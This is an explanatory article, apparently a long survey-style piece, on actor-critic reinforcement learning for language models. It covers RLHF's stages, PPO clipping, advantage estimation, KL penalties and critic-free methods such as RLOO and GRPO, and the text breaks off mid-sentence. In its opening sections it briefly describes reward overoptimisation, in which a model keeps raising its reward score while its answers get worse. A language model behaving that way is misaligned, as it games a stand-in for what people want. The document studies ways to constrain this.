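# Actor-critic training of language models: instability, sample efficiency and constraints against reward overoptimisation

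## What are the actor and the critic when a language model is trained?

Actor-critic training is a form of reinforcement learning in which two models learn together. The actor chooses actions, and the critic predicts how much reward will follow. To decide which actions to make more likely, the training procedure compares that prediction with what happened. When the actor is a language model, its actions are tokens, the words and word fragments it produces one at a time.

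Actor-critic training reached language models mainly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the process that turned text predictors into assistants that follow instructions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces RLHF's origins to economics, philosophy and optimal control as well as to recent machine learning. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) surveyed the field in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* and found that simpler methods without a critic have since become dominant. Some researchers argue, however, that a critic is worth using on long tasks.

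Actor-critic training is hard to get right. The actor and the critic depend on each other, so errors in one can cause errors in the other. Generating responses takes a lot of computation, so it matters how much a model learns from each one. The reward is only a stand-in for what people want, so past a certain point a language model can keep raising its score while its answers get worse. Researchers call this reward overoptimisation and have tried to prevent it by constraining the training. The training and these constraints use a few basic components, most of which are older than large language models.

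### The three stages of RLHF

Ouyang and colleagues (2022) used the best-known version of the recipe to build OpenAI's InstructGPT models, which they describe in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They started from GPT-3, a language model trained on internet text. In the first stage, supervised fine-tuning, they trained GPT-3 to imitate examples of good responses written by contractors, using about 13,000 prompts.

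The second stage produced a reward model. Labellers ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt, for some 33,000 prompts, and the team trained a model with 6 billion parameters to give each response a score that agreed with the rankings. For any pair of responses, the training loss is

loss = −log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) )

Here x is the prompt, y_w the response that the labeller preferred, y_l the other response, r the reward model's score, and σ the logistic function, which converts the gap between two scores into a probability between 0 and 1. If the gap is zero, a labeller should be equally likely to prefer either response. If it is 2, the labeller should prefer the higher-scoring response about 88% of the time. The loss depends only on gaps, so the team could shift all the scores by the same amount, and did so to make the labellers' own demonstrations average zero. The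 labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so even a reward model that fit the comparisons perfectly would reflect considerable disagreement.

In the third stage, reinforcement learning, the fine-tuned model generated about 256,000 responses to about 31,000 prompts. The reward model scored each response, with no human raters. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an actor-critic algorithm, adjusted the language model to make high-scoring kinds of response more likely.

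The reward in this last stage does not have to come from people. For mathematics or code, a program can check the answer and return a verifiable reward. Lambert points out in a lecture course on the subject that the reinforcement-learning algorithms are the same in both cases and only the source of the reward differs.

### Text as a chain of decisions

Ouyang and colleagues describe their setting as a bandit, a problem with a single decision. The model receives one prompt, produces one response and gets one reward, and then the episode ends. PPO's calculations instead treat each token as a separate decision in a Markov decision process.

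Yang and colleagues map the terms of reinforcement learning onto text generation. The state, sₜ, is the prompt plus the tokens generated so far. The action, aₜ, is the next token. The policy, π(aₜ | sₜ), is the language model, which assigns a probability to token aₜ in state sₜ. Appending the token produces the next state, sₜ₊₁. The reward is usually zero at every step until the response ends, when a reward model or a checker supplies a single number.

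Text generation is unusual among reinforcement-learning problems because appending a given token to a given text always yields the same new text, whereas the same push from a robot can leave a box in different places. The only randomness comes from the policy's choice of tokens.

The return, Gₜ, is the sum of the rewards from step t to the end. General treatments multiply later rewards by powers of a discount factor γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1 that reduces the weight of distant rewards. Language-model training usually sets γ to 1, which means no discount, as Ouyang and colleagues did. One reason to do this is that with γ at 0.99, a reward at the end of a response would shrink to about 0.00004 of its size at a token 1,000 steps earlier.

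The actor learns by the policy gradient, a formula for the direction in which to move the model's parameters so that expected reward rises:

∇J = E( Σₜ Ψₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) )

J is the expected reward, ∇ is the gradient with respect to the parameters, and E is an average over sampled responses. The term ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) is the change to the parameters that would make token aₜ more likely in that position. The weight Ψₜ (psi) scales this change and determines whether it makes the token more likely (positive Ψₜ) or less likely (negative Ψₜ).

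Several choices of Ψₜ are correct on average, and Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, set them out side by side. The simplest is the return. Subtracting a baseline, a number that may depend on the state but not on the token chosen there, leaves the average update unchanged while making individual updates less noisy. The natural baseline is the value, V(sₜ): the return to expect from state sₜ if the policy carries on writing as it normally would. Write Q(sₜ, aₜ) for the return to expect once the policy has picked token aₜ. The advantage is then the difference between them:

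A(sₜ, aₜ) = Q(sₜ, aₜ) − V(sₜ)

A token with an advantage above zero was better than the policy's average choice at that point. Schulman and colleagues note that using the advantage as the weight Ψₜ gives almost the lowest possible variance. The true values are unknown, so the critic, a neural network, learns to estimate V.

A reward model scores a finished response, while a critic predicts the score that an unfinished response will end up with, averaged over the ways the current actor tends to finish it. The correct value for the same half-written proof can therefore rise during training as the actor gets better at completing proofs, even though the reward for a complete proof has not changed. The two models are easy to confuse, especially because Ouyang and colleagues created their critic by copying their reward model and training the copy further.

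### From predictions to advantages

The smallest building block is the temporal-difference residual:

δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

The residual is the reward at this step, rₜ, plus the critic's prediction after the token, minus its prediction before the token. When γ is 1 and there is no reward until the end, the residual for each token before the last is the change in the critic's prediction. Schulman and colleagues show that if the critic is exactly right, the residual equals the advantage on average over the possible next states. In text, each token leads to only one next state, so the two are equal without averaging. Errors in the critic's predictions make the residual wrong too.

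At the other extreme, training can use no later predictions, only Gₜ − V(sₜ), the actual return minus the critic's prediction at step t. Errors in the critic do not bias this estimate, but it is noisy because it depends on everything the actor happened to write afterwards.

Generalised advantage estimation (GAE) covers the ground between the two by adding up residuals with shrinking weights:

Âₜ = δₜ + (γλ)δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

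The hat on Âₜ marks an estimate, and λ (lambda) is a setting from 0 to 1. When λ is 0, the estimate is just the first residual. When λ is 1, the intermediate predictions cancel in pairs and the sum equals the return minus V(sₜ). When λ is below 1, the estimate depends on the critic's later predictions, which is called bootstrapping.

Suppose a three-token response earns a final reward of 1, with no discounting, and the critic predicts 0.5 before the first token, 0.6 before the second and 0.9 before the third. The residuals are 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1, 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 and 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, where the last has no later prediction to include because the response is over. The advantages are calculated backwards from the last token. With λ = 0.5, the third token gets 0.1, the second 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.35, and the first 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.35 = 0.275.

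| Token | Critic's prediction before it | Residual (λ = 0) | Advantage at λ = 0.5 | Advantage at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.275 | 0.5 |
| Second | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.35 | 0.4 |
| Third | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

At λ = 1 the first token gets the most credit, 0.5, because the response ended well and the forecast was lowest at the start. But that token raised the forecast by only 0.1, and the other 0.4 comes from later residuals. At λ = 0.5 the weight on later residuals halves with each step of distance, and the largest advantage moves to the second token, which raised the forecast most.

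Whether that is an improvement depends on how accurate the critic is. Suppose the 0.9 was a mistake, and a better critic would have predicted 0.6 before the third token. At λ = 1 the second token's advantage is 0.4 with either critic, because the intermediate prediction cancels out. At λ = 0.5 the better critic lowers it from 0.35 to 0.2, so the actor would have learned from undeserved credit under the mistaken prediction.

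Schulman and colleagues regard this kind of error, bias, as more dangerous than noise, because a biased estimate can lead training to a poor solution however much data it has, while noise averages out with more samples. They also point out that a discount below 1 biases the update even with a perfect critic, while a λ below 1 does so only when the critic is inaccurate. Their experiments used simulated walking robots, but this part of the argument is mathematical and also applies to text.

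Lambert, in *Lecture 4*, gives 0.95 as a typical λ for language models. This has nearly the same effect as a λ of 1 over three tokens, but not over a long response. The final residual reaches a token 100 steps earlier with a weight of 0.95 to the power of 100, or about 0.6%. Updates for early tokens in a long answer therefore depend almost entirely on changes in the critic's forecast along the way, and hardly at all on the final residual.

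### How the two models learn

The critic learns by ordinary regression. Its target for each state is the advantage estimate plus the prediction it made when the actor wrote the response, and its loss is the squared distance from that target:

Ĝₜ = Âₜ + V_old(sₜ)  and  critic loss = ( V(sₜ) − Ĝₜ )²

In the three-token example, the targets at λ = 1 are all 1, the reward the response earned. At λ = 0.5 they are 0.775, 0.95 and 1, so the critic trains partly towards its own earlier predictions. Lambert stresses that the targets must stay fixed during the update, and describes a common safeguard that limits how far the critic's predictions can move from their old values in one update.

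For the actor, the difficulty is reuse. Generating responses takes time, and it would be wasteful to take one small step on each batch and throw it away. Yet Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, observed that repeated steps of the plain policy gradient on the same data often produce destructively large changes. PPO was their answer. It tracks the ratio between a token's probability now and its probability when the old policy wrote it:

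ρₜ = π(aₜ | sₜ) / π_old(aₜ | sₜ)

and it maximises

E( min( ρₜÂₜ , clip(ρₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Âₜ ) )

The clip function leaves the ratio unchanged if it is between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, and otherwise replaces it with the nearer limit. Ouyang and colleagues set ε (epsilon) to 0.2, a common choice.

If a token had a probability of 10% when the actor wrote it and ε is 0.2, the limits correspond to probabilities of 8% and 12%. If the token's advantage is positive, the objective rises until the probability reaches 12% and is flat after that, so the token contributes no further gradient. If the advantage is negative, the objective is flat once the probability falls below 8%. The minimum in the formula keeps the gradient active for tokens that have moved the wrong way. For example, if a token with a positive advantage has fallen to 7%, perhaps as a side effect of changes to other tokens, the unclipped term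 is the smaller of the two, and its gradient raises the probability again.

At the first step on a new batch, every ratio is 1 and the clip has no effect. Ouyang and colleagues divided each batch of 512 responses into eight minibatches and went through them once, so the clip could only take effect from the second minibatch onwards.

The original evidence for clipping is strong, but it comes from simulated robotics. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues compared several objectives on seven tasks, using a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1. Clipping with ε at 0.2 averaged 0.82. The same objective with no clipping or other limit averaged −0.39, worse than random. The policies were tiny networks with two layers of 64 units, and their rewards came from a physics simulator, so the results are weak evidence of how much a language model needs clipping.

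### Four models in memory

RLHF with PPO keeps four models loaded at once. Training updates the actor and the critic but not the reward model or the reference model, which is a copy of the actor from before reinforcement learning began. For models with 7 billion parameters at 16-bit precision, Lambert estimates that each takes about 14 gigabytes of memory, or 56 gigabytes in all, not counting gradients and other working data for training. If a program checks the answers, no reward model is needed.

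The four models do not have to be the same size. Ouyang and colleagues used a reward model and a critic with 6 billion parameters each, even when the actor had 175 billion. They did this partly to save compute and partly because reward models with 175 billion parameters trained less stably, which made them worse starting points for a critic.

In each round, the actor writes responses to a batch of prompts and the reward model scores them. The critic makes a prediction at every token, and the reference model computes the probability it would have given that token. The training program uses these numbers to compute the advantages and targets, then updates the actor and the critic. The next round uses the updated actor as the new "old" policy.

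### Three limits on the actor

The reference model is there to supply a penalty. In the form that Lambert gives, each token's reward is

rₜ = −β( log π(aₜ | sₜ) − log π_ref(aₜ | sₜ) )

with the reward model's score R(x, y) for the whole response added at the final token. π_ref is the reference model, and π here is the policy that wrote the response. β (beta) sets the price of disagreement, and Ouyang and colleagues used 0.02. If the actor gave a token a probability of 40% where the reference model gave it 10%, the difference in logarithms is about 1.39 and the charge about 0.028. A token that the actor likes less than the reference model does earns a small credit instead. Averaged over the actor's own responses, the difference in logarithms is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, which is zero only when they agree. This KL penalty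 also changes the critic's job, since its forecast now has to include the penalties still to come as well as the final score.

The KL penalty and PPO's clip both discourage change, but they measure it against different policies. The clip compares the actor with the policy that generated the current batch, which changes every round. A token whose probability grew by a factor of 1.2 each round, always within the clip's range, would be more than ten times as likely after 13 rounds. Even within a round, the clip does not strictly limit change. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as removing the incentive to push the probability ratio further, which only approximates a trust region (a zone around the old policy that the update may not leave). Because all tokens share the same parameters, an update on one can still move another out of range.

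The reference model, by contrast, stays fixed, so the KL penalty grows with the total distance the actor has moved from it. The penalty is subtracted from the reward. At a β of 0.02, one extra point of reward offsets 50 units of divergence, so an actor that finds a rich enough source of reward can still move far from the reference model.

Staying close to the reference model also does not preserve everything that model could do. Ouyang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning had made their models worse at some public language benchmarks. They tried to reverse this in a 1.3-billion-parameter model by raising β, with the original GPT-3 as the reference. Even with β at 2.0, a hundred times the default, performance on two reading-comprehension tests did not fully recover, and the reward fell considerably. Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the updates worked better.

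A constraint on a reward or a cost does not measure distance at all. Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning*, give the general form:

maximise J(π) subject to Jᵢ(π) ≥ dᵢ for every i from 1 to m

J(π) is the expected reward that training tries to raise. Each Jᵢ(π) is the expected total of some other reward, and dᵢ is the level it must reach. Reversing the signs turns a minimum on a reward into a maximum on a cost. For example, a developer might maximise a helpfulness score while keeping the average harm score below some level. An actor can break this constraint while staying close to its reference model, if the reference model was already harmful, and can satisfy it after moving far from the reference model.

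A fixed penalty also lets enough helpfulness offset any amount of harm, whereas a constraint doesn't penalise harm below the ceiling and lets no amount of helpfulness make up for harm above it. Algorithms often enforce the constraint through a Lagrange multiplier, a weight on the constrained quantity that rises while the actor breaks the constraint and falls once the actor satisfies it with some margin. Because each Jᵢ is an expected return, a second critic can learn to predict it.

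The names of these limits overlap in the literature. Trust region policy optimisation, which PPO was designed to simplify, imposes a strict mathematical constraint on the KL divergence from the previous policy. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues also tested a version of PPO that replaced the clip with a penalty on the same divergence. The penalty's coefficient doubled after any update that moved more than 1.5 times the target distance and halved after any that fell short by the same factor. This penalty has the same name and nearly the same formula as the one in RLHF, but it does not limit how far the actor ends up from where it started. InstructGPT's training combined a clip of 0.2 with a KL penalty for diverging from the fine-tuned model, and set no constraint on any separate reward or cost.

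## Why did RLHF adopt a critic, and why did many later drop it?

In an actor-critic update, the critic supplies the baseline, and PPO came with a critic. But a baseline does not have to come from a trained model, because it has to meet very few mathematical conditions. Most of the methods that replaced PPO calculate it from the rewards of other responses.

### Why subtracting a baseline is safe

Take a state s and a baseline b(s) that is the same whichever token the policy picks. The baseline's contribution to the average update is

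E( b(s) ∇ log π(a | s) ) = b(s) Σₐ π(a | s) ∇ log π(a | s) = b(s) Σₐ ∇π(a | s) = b(s) ∇1 = 0

The first equality writes the average as a sum over tokens. The second holds because ∇ log π equals ∇π / π, and the third because the probabilities of all the tokens add up to 1 however the parameters change. The proof works only if b does not depend on the token picked, because otherwise b could not move outside the sum. So b can be a constant, a critic's prediction for the state, or the reward of a different response to the same prompt, as long as the policy sampled the two responses independently.

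Subtracting a baseline from the reward makes policy updates less noisy. Suppose a policy picks token A with probability σ(θ) and token B otherwise, and the two are currently equally likely. The gradient of the log-probability with respect to θ is then 0.5 for A and −0.5 for B. If A earns a reward of 11 and B earns 10, the update without a baseline is 5.5 when the policy samples A and −5 when it samples B. The average update, 0.25, correctly raises A's probability, but the individual updates are about twenty times larger and half of them lower it. With a baseline of 10.5, the update is 0.25 for either token (0.5 × 0.5 for A and −0.5 × −0.5 for B), so the average is unchanged and there is no noise.

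Real problems are never this tidy, and a bad baseline can add noise. For one parameter, write g for the gradient of the log-probability and R for the reward. The variance of the update is E( (R − b)²g² ) minus a term that does not depend on b, and it is smallest at

b* = E( R g² ) / E( g² )

This is an average reward that gives more weight to samples with large gradients. The plain expected reward is usually close to it and much easier to estimate, so nearly every method estimates that instead.

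### What a trained critic offers

A critic can estimate the expected reward for a prompt even when the actor samples only one response to it, because the critic generalises from other prompts. Suppose the actor solves one problem 90% of the time and another 10% of the time. With an accurate critic, a correct answer to the easy problem gets an advantage of 0.1 and a correct answer to the hard one gets 0.9. A baseline averaged over the whole batch would give both answers the same advantage.

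A critic also makes a separate prediction at every token, so it can assign credit within a response. If a solution is correct until the actor drops a minus sign, a good critic's prediction might then fall from 0.8 to 0.1. With λ at 0, the token with the error gets an advantage of −0.7 and the correct steps before it get roughly zero. A baseline that depends only on the prompt can't distinguish the error from the steps before it.

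### How the critic entered RLHF: a short history

Researchers trained text generators with critics well before RLHF. *An Actor-Critic Algorithm for Sequence Prediction* (Bahdanau, Brakel and colleagues, 2016) trained small recurrent networks to translate, using as the reward BLEU, an automatic measure of how far a translation overlaps with a reference translation. The critic was a separate network that predicted a score for every possible next word. Unlike critics in RLHF, it had the advantage of receiving the correct translation as an input. The researchers first trained the critic on the output of a frozen actor, then trained the two together.

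Bahdanau and colleagues compared the actor-critic method with REINFORCE, a policy-gradient method from 1992 that weights each update by the actual return minus a baseline. Their results were mixed and anticipated later arguments about the critic. On German-to-English translation, with the actor always choosing its most likely word, ordinary supervised training scored 19.33 BLEU, REINFORCE with a simple learned baseline scored 20.92, and the full actor-critic method scored 21.66. REINFORCE with the critic's predictions as its baseline scored highest, at 22.24. On a much larger English-French dataset, actor-critic training instead beat REINFORCE with the critic by about one point. Bahdanau and colleagues also cited work from the same period that got good translations from REINFORCE with a baseline computed from several samples, and suggested that REINFORCE's noise was often manageable.

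*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) brought PPO into the field. The team worked at OpenAI and took PPO from the company's existing reinforcement-learning library. They trained a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 on 2 million sampled responses per run, for tasks such as continuing a story in a cheerful tone. Although the reward model was trained on only 5,000 human comparisons, people preferred the trained model's continuations to the original model's at least 86% of the time. The critic was a small output layer attached to the policy, so the actor and critic shared almost all their parameters. Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, a reproduction of the original code, calls this layer a value head.

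In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) used separate networks for the policy and critic because they worried that early updates to the critic would partly destroy what the policy had learned in pretraining. The critic was the same size as the policy and started from the reward model's parameters. In a direct comparison, separate networks earned clearly more reward than a shared one but needed more memory. Preliminary experiments in *AlpacaFarm* (2023), a simulation framework for RLHF research, later supported starting the critic from the reward model, which worked much better than starting it from the supervised model.

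InstructGPT still used a separate critic initialised from the reward model, and applied this setup to general instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that labellers preferred the outputs of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. This result greatly improved PPO's reputation, but it was evidence for the whole training recipe and did not isolate the critic's contribution.

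### The case against PPO's machinery

Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) argued in *Back to Basics* that PPO solves problems that RLHF mostly does not have. In robotics or games, training starts from a random policy, so rewards vary widely and a large update can ruin the policy. RLHF starts from a language model that has already been through pretraining and supervised fine-tuning. In one such Llama model, after the first token, the most likely token held about 60% of the probability at each step and the top 16 held over 90%, out of a vocabulary of 32,000. They reasoned that with so few likely tokens, updates should already have fairly little noise, so accepting a critic's bias to reduce it further is not worthwhile.

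They also questioned treating each token as a decision. Because the only reward comes at the end and the policy is the only source of randomness, the whole response can count as one action, as in a bandit problem.

To test the first claim, they ran PPO on Llama-7B with λ at 0, 0.5, 0.95 and 1. Reward was highest at λ = 1 and fell as the method relied more on the critic's later predictions. They then removed PPO's clip, which had been active less than 5% of the time on average. This made no real difference or helped slightly.

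The main comparison used two human-preference datasets, one of Reddit post summaries and one of conversations labelled for helpfulness and harmlessness. The starting model was Pythia-6.9B for both datasets, and the conversations were also used to train Llama-7B. GPT-4, in place of human judges, compared each method's responses with the dataset's reference responses on 1,000 test prompts. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each method won. "Vanilla policy gradient" is PPO with λ set to 1 and without clipping or the probability ratio. It keeps a learned baseline but does not bootstrap. RLOO computes its baseline from several responses to the same prompt.

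| Method | Baseline | Summaries, Pythia | Dialogue, Pythia | Dialogue, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Critic, with bootstrapping | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
| Vanilla policy gradient | Critic, no bootstrapping | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
| REINFORCE | Moving average of past rewards | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| RLOO, 2 responses per prompt | The other response | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 |
| RLOO, 4 responses per prompt | The other three responses | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |

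PPO came last of these methods in every column. The largest gap, 20.3 points for Llama, is between PPO and the vanilla policy gradient, which both train a critic. Replacing the learned baseline with a moving average added only 3 points. Clipping hardly mattered in the separate test, so the most likely cause of the large gap is bootstrapping, which relies on the critic's later predictions. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against bootstrapping than against having a critic at all. RLOO's further gains partly reflect extra sampling, since they come with two or four responses to each prompt.

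The 32.0 is also suspect because the PPO-trained Llama model's answers were so short. They averaged 16.5 tokens, against 39.1 for the vanilla policy gradient and 60.6 for RLOO with four responses. When asked why it hurts to stretch too hard, the PPO model replied with one nine-word sentence, while the RLOO model explained the strain and inflammation and advised stretching gradually. GPT-4 was told to choose the more helpful answer, so terse answers were likely to lose. The result looks more like a PPO run that went wrong than a fair measure of what PPO can do. On summaries, which are meant to be short, PPO trailed the vanilla policy gradient by only 2.8 points.

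Ahmadian and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study reward overoptimisation or check GPT-4's verdicts against human ones. The responses were also short. Their argument for dropping the critic, which rests on low-variance updates and a single final reward, is most convincing for a 60-token reply. These experiments cannot show whether it holds for a proof or a programming session of tens of thousands of tokens.

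### Baselines from sampled rewards

RLOO stands for REINFORCE leave-one-out, which Kool and colleagues proposed in 2019. The actor writes k responses to the same prompt, and each response's baseline is the average reward of the others:

Aᵢ = Rᵢ − ( 1 / (k − 1) ) Σⱼ≠ᵢ Rⱼ

The proof above applies exactly because a response's own reward never enters its baseline. Ahmadian and colleagues compare this baseline to a value function that has no parameters and is estimated afresh at every training step. It cannot lag behind the actor as a critic can, but it is noisy. With k responses, the variance of the advantage is k / (k − 1) times what a perfect baseline would give, which is double for two responses and a third more for four.

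ReMax, a method from 2023, has the actor generate one extra response per prompt greedily, taking the most likely token at every step. It subtracts this response's reward, as a baseline, from the rewards of the sampled responses, but does not train the actor on the greedy response. Ahmadian and colleagues preferred RLOO because it trains the actor on every generated response.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024 for mathematical reasoning, became far more widely used. It keeps PPO's probability ratio and clip, but replaces the critic with a group of responses to the same prompt. The advantage is the reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

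Aᵢ = ( Rᵢ − mean(R) ) / std(R)

Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right"), a 2025 revision, omits GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards. If a checker gives four responses to a maths problem rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.433.

| Method | Advantage of the correct response | Advantage of each wrong response |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.75 / 0.433 ≈ 1.73 | −0.25 / 0.433 ≈ −0.58 |
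| Dr. GRPO | 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 | 0 − 0.25 = −0.25 |
| RLOO | 1 − 0 = 1 | 0 − 1/3 ≈ −0.33 |
| ReMax, greedy response wrong | 1 − 0 = 1 | 0 − 0 = 0 |
| ReMax, greedy response correct | 1 − 1 = 0 | 0 − 1 = −1 |

Dr. GRPO subtracts the mean reward of the whole group, including the response being scored. This breaks the rule that a baseline must not depend on that response, but the only effect is to make every advantage (k − 1) / k times RLOO's, where k is the number of responses per prompt. With four responses, RLOO's advantages are exactly 4/3 of Dr. GRPO's. A slightly higher learning rate makes up for the difference.

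### What dividing by the standard deviation does

The division in GRPO cannot be undone this way, because the divisor differs from prompt to prompt. With groups of eight:

| Correct out of 8 | GRPO: correct / wrong | Dr. GRPO: correct / wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.65 / −0.38 | 0.875 / −0.125 |
| 4 | 1 / −1 | 0.5 / −0.5 |
| 7 | 0.38 / −2.65 | 0.125 / −0.875 |

GRPO and Dr. GRPO both give the largest advantages to a rare success on a hard prompt and a rare failure on an easy one, but the effect is stronger in GRPO. The absolute values of the eight advantages for a prompt with one success add up to 44% of the total for a prompt with four successes under Dr. GRPO, and 66% under GRPO.

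For large groups the change has a neat description. Let p be the actor's probability of solving a given prompt. Without the division, the average update follows ∇p, so training maximises the success rate. The standard deviation of a reward that is either 0 or 1 is √(p(1 − p)), and dividing by it gives

∇p / √(p(1 − p)) = ∇( 2 arcsin √p )

Training then maximises a different function of the success rate, one that is steep near 0 and near 1. Raising a prompt's success rate from 1% to 2% is worth about four times as much as raising it from 50% to 51%, and so is raising it from 98% to 99%. Someone who cares about hard problems may want the extra weight at low success rates, but it is harder to see why anyone would want it at high ones.

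Dividing by the standard deviation can also amplify noise in a learned reward model. Rewards of 2.01, 2.00, 2.00 and 2.00 produce the same advantages, 1.73 and −0.58, as rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0. A difference of a hundredth of a point, which is probably noise, therefore affects the actor's update as much as the difference between a right and a wrong answer.

GRPO's original loss also averages over the tokens of each response before averaging over responses. If two wrong answers have the same advantage and one is ten times longer, the loss penalises each token in the longer one a tenth as much, which can encourage long wrong answers. Dr. GRPO removes this division by length too.

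REINFORCE++, also from 2025, standardises rewards over the whole batch, so in its basic form it needs only one response per prompt. However, its baseline doesn't account for how hard each prompt is. If a batch holds one prompt with rewards 1, 0, 0, 0 and another with 1, 1, 1, 0, the overall mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so correct responses to either prompt get 1 and wrong ones get −1. A variant restores the comparison within each prompt by first subtracting the mean reward for that prompt's responses, and uses the batch only to set the scale.

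### One number for every token

These methods all give a response a single score and apply it to each of its tokens, although REINFORCE++ also subtracts from each token's score the KL penalties that come after it. In the worked example, GRPO assigns −0.58 to every token of a wrong answer, including those in the correct steps before the mistake. Every token of the correct answer gets 1.73, even if the answer contains an unnecessary detour.

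The update is still correct on average, except for GRPO's rescaling. Sound steps appear more often in correct answers than in wrong ones, so their average credit is positive over many samples. But learning depends on that averaging, and in longer responses, more irrelevant tokens receive the same score as the few that decided the outcome. How much this slows learning in practice has to be measured, and in 2026 researchers directly compared the sample efficiency of the two approaches.

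### What dropping the critic saves and costs

Dropping the critic saves memory. The parameters of a 7-billion-parameter critic take up 14 gigabytes, but training it with the usual Adam optimiser setup takes about 112 gigabytes, or 16 bytes per parameter, because the setup also stores gradients, running averages and a high-precision copy of the parameters. Without a critic, training also has one less network to update, with no learning rate or λ to tune for it.

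Liu, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Proximal Policy Optimization*, call the shift away from critics "largely pragmatic", a response to critics' computational demands and their poor predictions on long reasoning tasks. The team's measurements, on mathematics with checkable answers, suggest that the computational demand is mostly memory use. Replacing PPO's full-size critic with two much smaller ones brought resource use down to roughly GRPO's level. Peak memory fell by 20%, but each training step, which took around 800 seconds, became only about 20 seconds faster. If small critics work well enough, memory use is also a much weaker reason to drop critics.

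The drawbacks of training without a critic appear during sampling. With four responses per prompt, a batch of 512 responses covers 128 prompts instead of 512. The actor also learns nothing from a group in which every response earns the same reward, because all the advantages are zero. For a problem that the actor solves 10% of the time, this happens in about 66% of groups of four and 43% of groups of eight. A critic that predicted 0.1 would still give a small negative advantage to each failure and a large positive one to a lone success.

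Using groups also causes delays, because the advantage of a response can't be computed until every response in its group is finished. If one response in twenty runs very long, about a third of groups of eight will contain at least one of them. The delay is trivial for short chat replies, and ordinary PPO also waits for its batch. It matters more when a rollout is an hour-long agent session, and when the training system would otherwise update the actor as results come in. A group also needs several attempts from the same starting point, which is easy to arrange for a maths problem but hard for a live conversation.

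A critic avoids these drawbacks, but it has to be accurate enough to be worth training. In a group of four responses, the baseline for each response is the average of the other three rewards. On a problem with a 25% success rate, this average estimates the success rate with a typical error of 0.25. A critic with a smaller typical error provides a less noisy baseline. To improve on a group of sixteen, its typical error would have to be below about 0.11.

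## Why are a critic's predictions so often wrong?

A critic is worth training only if its predictions are accurate, and on long responses they are often poor. Researchers blame bad starting points, training targets that barely include the final reward, a loss that favours flat predictions, and too little computation per prediction. Nearly all their evidence comes from tasks with verifiable rewards, mostly in mathematics, so it may not fully apply to reward models trained on human preferences.

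### Explained variance

The usual measure of a critic's quality is explained variance:

EV = 1 − Var(G − V) / Var(G)

G is the return, V the critic's prediction, and Var the variance over a batch. Explained variance is 1 if the critic predicts every outcome exactly and 0 if it does no better than a constant, and it has no lower limit. When λ is 1, G − V is the advantage, so explained variance directly measures how much the critic reduces the noise in the advantages, as *Le Critique* (2026) points out.

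Even a perfect critic scores below 1 when outcomes are partly random. Suppose the actor solves half the prompts 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time, for rewards of 0 or 1. The rewards have a variance of 0.25. A critic that correctly predicts 0.9 and 0.1 leaves a variance of 0.09, which gives an explained variance of 0.64. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *EVPO*, put the relationship in general form:

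EV = ( variance of true values − variance of the critic's errors ) / variance of returns

In the example this is (0.16 − 0) / 0.25 = 0.64. A critic that confused the two kinds of prompt would be off by 0.8 in both directions and score (0.16 − 0.64) / 0.25 = −1.92. The critic helps if its score is positive, while a negative score means it makes the advantages noisier than a constant baseline would.

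Pan and colleagues tested this on language models playing simple games. In FrozenLake, where the player crosses a slippery grid without falling into holes, they added random noise to a trained critic's predictions. The actor's performance fell steadily as the noise grew and eventually collapsed. They also built a method that uses the critic when explained variance is positive and the average reward of the batch otherwise. In Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, its best success rate was 60.4%, against 31.4% for PPO and 15.6% for GRPO. The gap was much smaller on mathematics, at 41.6% against 37.3% for PPO and 37.9% for GRPO. Each figure is a run's best result on only 32 problems, with 16 attempts at each, so the mathematics result is weak evidence.

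Explained variance also misses two kinds of error. Adding 0.3 to every prediction does not change it, because a constant shift does not affect variance. And in the example above, a critic could score 0.64 by predicting a constant 0.9 or 0.1 throughout each solution, so its predictions would not change after a mistake in the middle.

### A bad starting point

InstructGPT's critic began as a copy of the reward model, a choice supported by early experiments on chat responses. *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (Yuan, Yue et al., 2025) found that the same choice ruined training on long chains of thought, the step-by-step reasoning a model writes before its answer. The ByteDance team trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on competition mathematics, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. Under ordinary PPO, the model's responses soon became much shorter and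 less accurate.

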